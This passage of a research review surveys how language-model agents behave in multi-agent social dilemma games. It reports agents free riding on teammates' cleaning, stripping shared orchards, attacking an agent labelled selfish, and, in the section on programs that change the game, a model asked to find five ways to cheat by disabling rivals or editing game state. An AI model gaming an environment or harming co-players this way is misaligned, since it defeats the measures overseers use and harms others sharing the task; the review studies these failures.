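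The Clean Up figure is hard to interpret as evidence of cooperation. A learner can earn a high reward in a single scenario by letting the bots clean, and Wang and colleagues do not distinguish this from doing a share of the cleaning. They also define the learner's aim as maximising the team's reward, which leaves out much of the conflict that makes these games dilemmas.

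## How do language-model agents behave in the same environments?

Language-model agents can discover many of a game's hidden rules within five trials, but most still fail in the same ways as self-interested reinforcement learners. They leave the cleaning to others in Clean Up and strip the orchard in Commons Harvest. The fullest evidence comes from OpenSocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026. They tested eight models in extended versions of both games.

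### A player that reads and takes notes

Unlike reinforcement learners in training, the models in OpenSocialJax don't change as they play. At each step, the software sends the model a text message containing a map of the cells in view, the available actions, what the agent has seen others do, and the agent's own notes. The model replies with one action and at most one edit to its notes.

After each trial, the model condenses its notes into a short list of lessons. It starts the next trial with that list, plus two records that the software keeps: the rules the agent has observed and a summary of each earlier trial. Agents cannot talk to one another or see one another's scores.

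Guo and colleagues hid some of the rules, so that agents would have something to learn. In OpenCleanup, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two base tools in the right order. There are 16 possible ordered pairs, and seven of them have an effect. The effects can be assigned to the pairs in

16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600

ways. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine which stage of each colour pays most and which grows back fastest. Each of these ten rankings has six possible orders, which gives 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sets of rules.

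Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same rules. Each model did this three times in each game, with a different map and rules each time.

The agents adapted quickly in OpenCleanup. GPT-6 Sol's agents labelled 30 per cent of their steps as exploration in the first trial and 3 per cent in later trials. The team got its first apple at step 145 in the first trial and at about step 74 in later trials. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from step 157 to step 47, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from step 390 to step 257. Some of the improvement came from the software, which recorded every tool's effect for the agent.

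A model's behaviour also depends on how the game is presented to it and what controls it has. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, gave Qwen3-4B the basic controls of Clean Up. It fired the cleaning beam on 96 per cent of its turns but never turned to face the dirt, so the team ate nothing. They then let the model choose from a list of feasible tasks, such as cleaning a particular spot, and a planner carried out the moves. The untrained model still got no apples, but after training on the team's total reward, seven agents ate about 93 per episode. A team that leaves the river dirty may therefore be unable to clean it rather than unwilling.

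### Who cleans the river?

In OpenCleanup, the effective number of cleaners fell over the five trials for seven of the eight models. Guo and colleagues compared this with total cleaning between the second and fifth trials to distinguish division of labour from free riding.

| Model | Cleaning and returns in later trials | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Cleaning stayed high, and returns held or rose | Specialisation |
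| GLM-5.3-Flash | Cleaning fell slightly, and returns fell | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Cleaning and returns both fell | Free riding |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Cleaning rose | Slow mastery of the tools |

One GPT-6 Sol agent's record illustrates the slide into free riding. It ate 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second, and cleared no waste in either. It had watched three teammates work on the river and noted that it should let them clean while it harvested. In the third trial, it did not head for the river until step 116, when it found no apples in the orchard and all four teammates standing there too.

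Guo and colleagues suggest that agents undervalue cleaning because each sees only the apples it eats. After a good trial, an agent credits its own harvesting and overlooks the cleaning that made the apples grow. The instructions also encourage this by telling each agent that only its own apples count towards its score. These models were told to pursue their own score, and they might clean more under other instructions.

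Each model's trend rests on only three independent runs, because the five agents in a team influence one another and the five trials in a run build on one another. Agreement between models makes the general decline more convincing. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, at least seven of eight models would show a fall only about 3.5 per cent of the time. That figure is somewhat too low, because it treats the models' results as independent when all the models played the same three maps and sets of rules. The evidence is good enough to establish the decline, but not to rank models whose results are close.

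### Why every orchard died

No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial of OpenHarvest, even though the instructions told agents that a patch eaten bare never recovers. The agents kept learning the hidden payoffs through all five trials and ended up knowing most of them, but some used this knowledge better than others.

| Model | Payoffs known after five trials | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Return per agent |
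|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

GPT-6 Sol knew slightly more of the payoffs than Claude Opus 5.5 but earned about a quarter less. Most models ate many apples before the apples reached the stage with the highest payoff. This may not be a mistake, because a teammate can take any apple left to ripen.

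Claude Opus 5.5's teams kept their orchards going much longer than the other teams did. After the first trial, one of its agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchards lasted longest in the second trial and were depleted sooner after that. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back wouldn't benefit them, because other agents would strip the patches anyway. Those agents were copies of the same model, and many of them had also started out intending to wait.

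Training on a shared reward seems to work better. Mao and Perrault's small models learned to keep more patches alive in Commons Harvest, although their total reward hardly rose.

### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams, in which Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each controlled one agent. They again ran each game three times.

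In OpenCleanup's mixed team, Claude's share of the cleaning grew from trial to trial, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Claude recorded this imbalance in a note, writing that agent D never cleaned and that its own best role was to clear the light waste.

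Guo and colleagues' conclusion that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good may give the teammates too little credit. The same note lists three other agents that were lightening waste, and Claude's share of the cleaning excludes this work if it counts only cleared tiles. Running the same four teammates with a fifth agent that never cleans would show how much depended on Claude.

On a mixed team in OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing that "Apples held back mostly go to others". It still tried to pick each apple at its most valuable stage. The team emptied the orchard about as fast as the other models' teams did, and Claude's return dropped to their level.

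These notes are better evidence of why an agent acted than an explanation given afterwards, because the software shows them to the model again before it acts. They could still mislead, because agents are told to write about what the others are doing, which makes strategic remarks more likely, and because Guo and colleagues quote only a selection. None of their experiments directly tests the notes' influence by changing one lesson between trials and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

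### Older models in Commons Harvest

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt with much weaker models. GPT-4 chose the actions and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection. These OpenAI models date from 2022 and 2023, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

Three agents shared an orchard with six apple trees. They could walk to a place, explore, stay put or fire at another player to remove it for five steps. The experimenters told some groups to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and gave the rest no personality. Each condition had ten runs. Groups with no personality earned the most and cooperative groups the least.

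Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to how rarely the cooperative agents fired. These agents seemed to take cooperation to mean never attacking, even when an attack might have protected a tree. All the groups moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often, so the personalities changed how agents treated one another more than how they treated the trees. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports a related problem in another shared-resource simulation, where agents told to be altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved.

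In a further test, the experimenters announced to everyone that one agent, Pedro, was entirely selfish. The other two then aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at Pedro, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random targeting. Pedro had also been told to act selfishly, so the attacks could be punishment for his behaviour or a response to the announcement. If the agents still attacked Pedro when he harvested carefully, they would be responding to the announcement.

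The agents also played against two of Melting Pot's greedy bots and earned less than the bots did. The bots attacked almost five times as often, but the agents' shots were more than twice as likely to hit. In half the runs, though, at least one agent earned more than a bot.

### Policies written as code

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write one for Gathering and one for Clean Up. All ten agents ran the same program, which could read the whole map and the agent's number. Each model then revised its program three times.

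In the reward-only condition, the model received its previous program and the average reward. With richer feedback, it also received the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both conditions, the model's instructions were to achieve a high reward per agent. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Game and model | Efficiency, reward only | Efficiency, richer feedback | Equality, reward only | Equality, richer feedback |
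|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Equality can fall below zero here because each shot of the cleaning beam costs 1, which leaves some agents with a negative return.

Richer feedback helped most in Clean Up, and Gallego has a plausible explanation. If a group earns the same low reward with one cleaner as with eight, the model can't tell from reward alone whether to add or remove cleaners. Low sustainability suggests too few cleaners, because the apples run out early, while low equality suggests too many, because cleaning lowers the cleaners' own reward and mostly benefits the rest. Gathering doesn't have this ambiguity. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because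 Gemini's three runs in Clean Up ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with richer feedback.

The programs also differed with the feedback the model received. With richer feedback in Gathering, the model's program assigned each agent the cells it could reach before anyone else, and no agent fired. With reward alone, the program divided the map into fixed strips and included rules for chasing and shooting rivals, which wasted time. In Clean Up, richer feedback led to a program that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose and sent them to the best firing positions. A program written with reward alone let only four of the ten agents clean, each at its own fixed level of pollution.

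The cleaners in such a schedule may still do badly. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, redesign the instructions and feedback given to the program-writing model. It worked towards one of two goals, the group's total reward or the return of the worst-off agent. These are the results for Gemini in Clean Up, averaged over two runs per goal:

| Goal | Efficiency | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
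|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Worst-off agent's return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the goal was to protect the worst-off agent instead of maximising the group's total, Gemini's groups lost almost no efficiency, while Sonnet's fell from 3.12 to 2.57. The programs gave agents fixed roles when the goal was the group's total, but three of the four runs across both models produced a rota when the goal was to protect the worst-off agent. For example, each agent could add its number, from 0 to 9, to the number of 100-step periods that have passed, and clean when the last digit of the sum is 0, 1 or 2. Three agents are then always cleaning, and each agent cleans for 300 of every 1,000 steps. In the fourth run, all the agents switched together between cleaning and eating.

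Gallego acknowledges that using one program for all the agents turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. No agent can decide to skip its turn. The programs show that language models can design fair ways to divide work and territory, but they do not show that separate agents would keep to them.

### Programs that change the game

Another problem is that a program with access to the game's internal state may be able to alter it as well as read it. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat in Clean Up, and it found five. Some interfered with the players, for instance by disabling rivals, and others changed the river or the orchard directly.

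One cheating agent among nine simple apple collectors raised its return from 17 to as much as 1,000. Disabling nine agents that could clean gained the cheater nothing, because no agent was left to clean the river. When the cheater created apples for everyone, the group reached a higher efficiency than any honest program achieved. A good score on the social measures therefore doesn't prove that the agents cooperated or followed the rules. Gallego found no cheating in the main experiments, where nobody had asked for it.

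### Which expected behaviours have appeared?

The contest's list of expected behaviours remains mostly untested for language models on a grid.

| Behaviour | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | No clear case, and some agents cleaned less because others were cleaning |
| Sanctioning | Attacks on an agent that the experimenters had called selfish |
| Coalition formation | Alliances that the experimenters offered |
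| Resource sharing | Claude Opus 5.5 left apples to regrow, then stopped |
| Convention following | Newcomers learned some hidden rules, mostly from their own punishments |
| Territoriality | A division of the map in programs that controlled every agent |
| Deception | Bluffing in a card game whose rules call for it |
| Teaching, stubbornness, bargaining, resisting temptation | No direct test in these experiments |

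Agents in OpenCleanup have no action that hits another player, so punishment with a beam could not have been observed there. OpenHarvest has such an action, and a Claude agent in a mixed team noted that zapping the worst over-harvester once or twice had not stopped it. These zaps are closer to a sanction than the attacks on Pedro, since the agent was responding to harvesting it had seen. But a hit also removes a competitor for 12 steps, so the motive is uncertain.

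The evidence on coalitions and deception comes from Zeng and Rudzicz, who offered secret alliances to twelve models. Only four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, went on to play the games. Larger models might use an alliance differently.

Reciprocity is the most notable gap, because language models can already describe what their teammates do. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) proposes an agent that reasons about other players' minds. In games without a grid, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, and that contracts and third-party mediators were the most effective remedies. Agents in OpenSocialJax had more reason to reciprocate, since they met the same teammates for five trials. Yet the GPT-6 Sol agent did the opposite of what a reciprocator would do. It stayed in the orchard while its teammates cleaned, and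 it left for the river when they were all in the orchard and the apples had run out.
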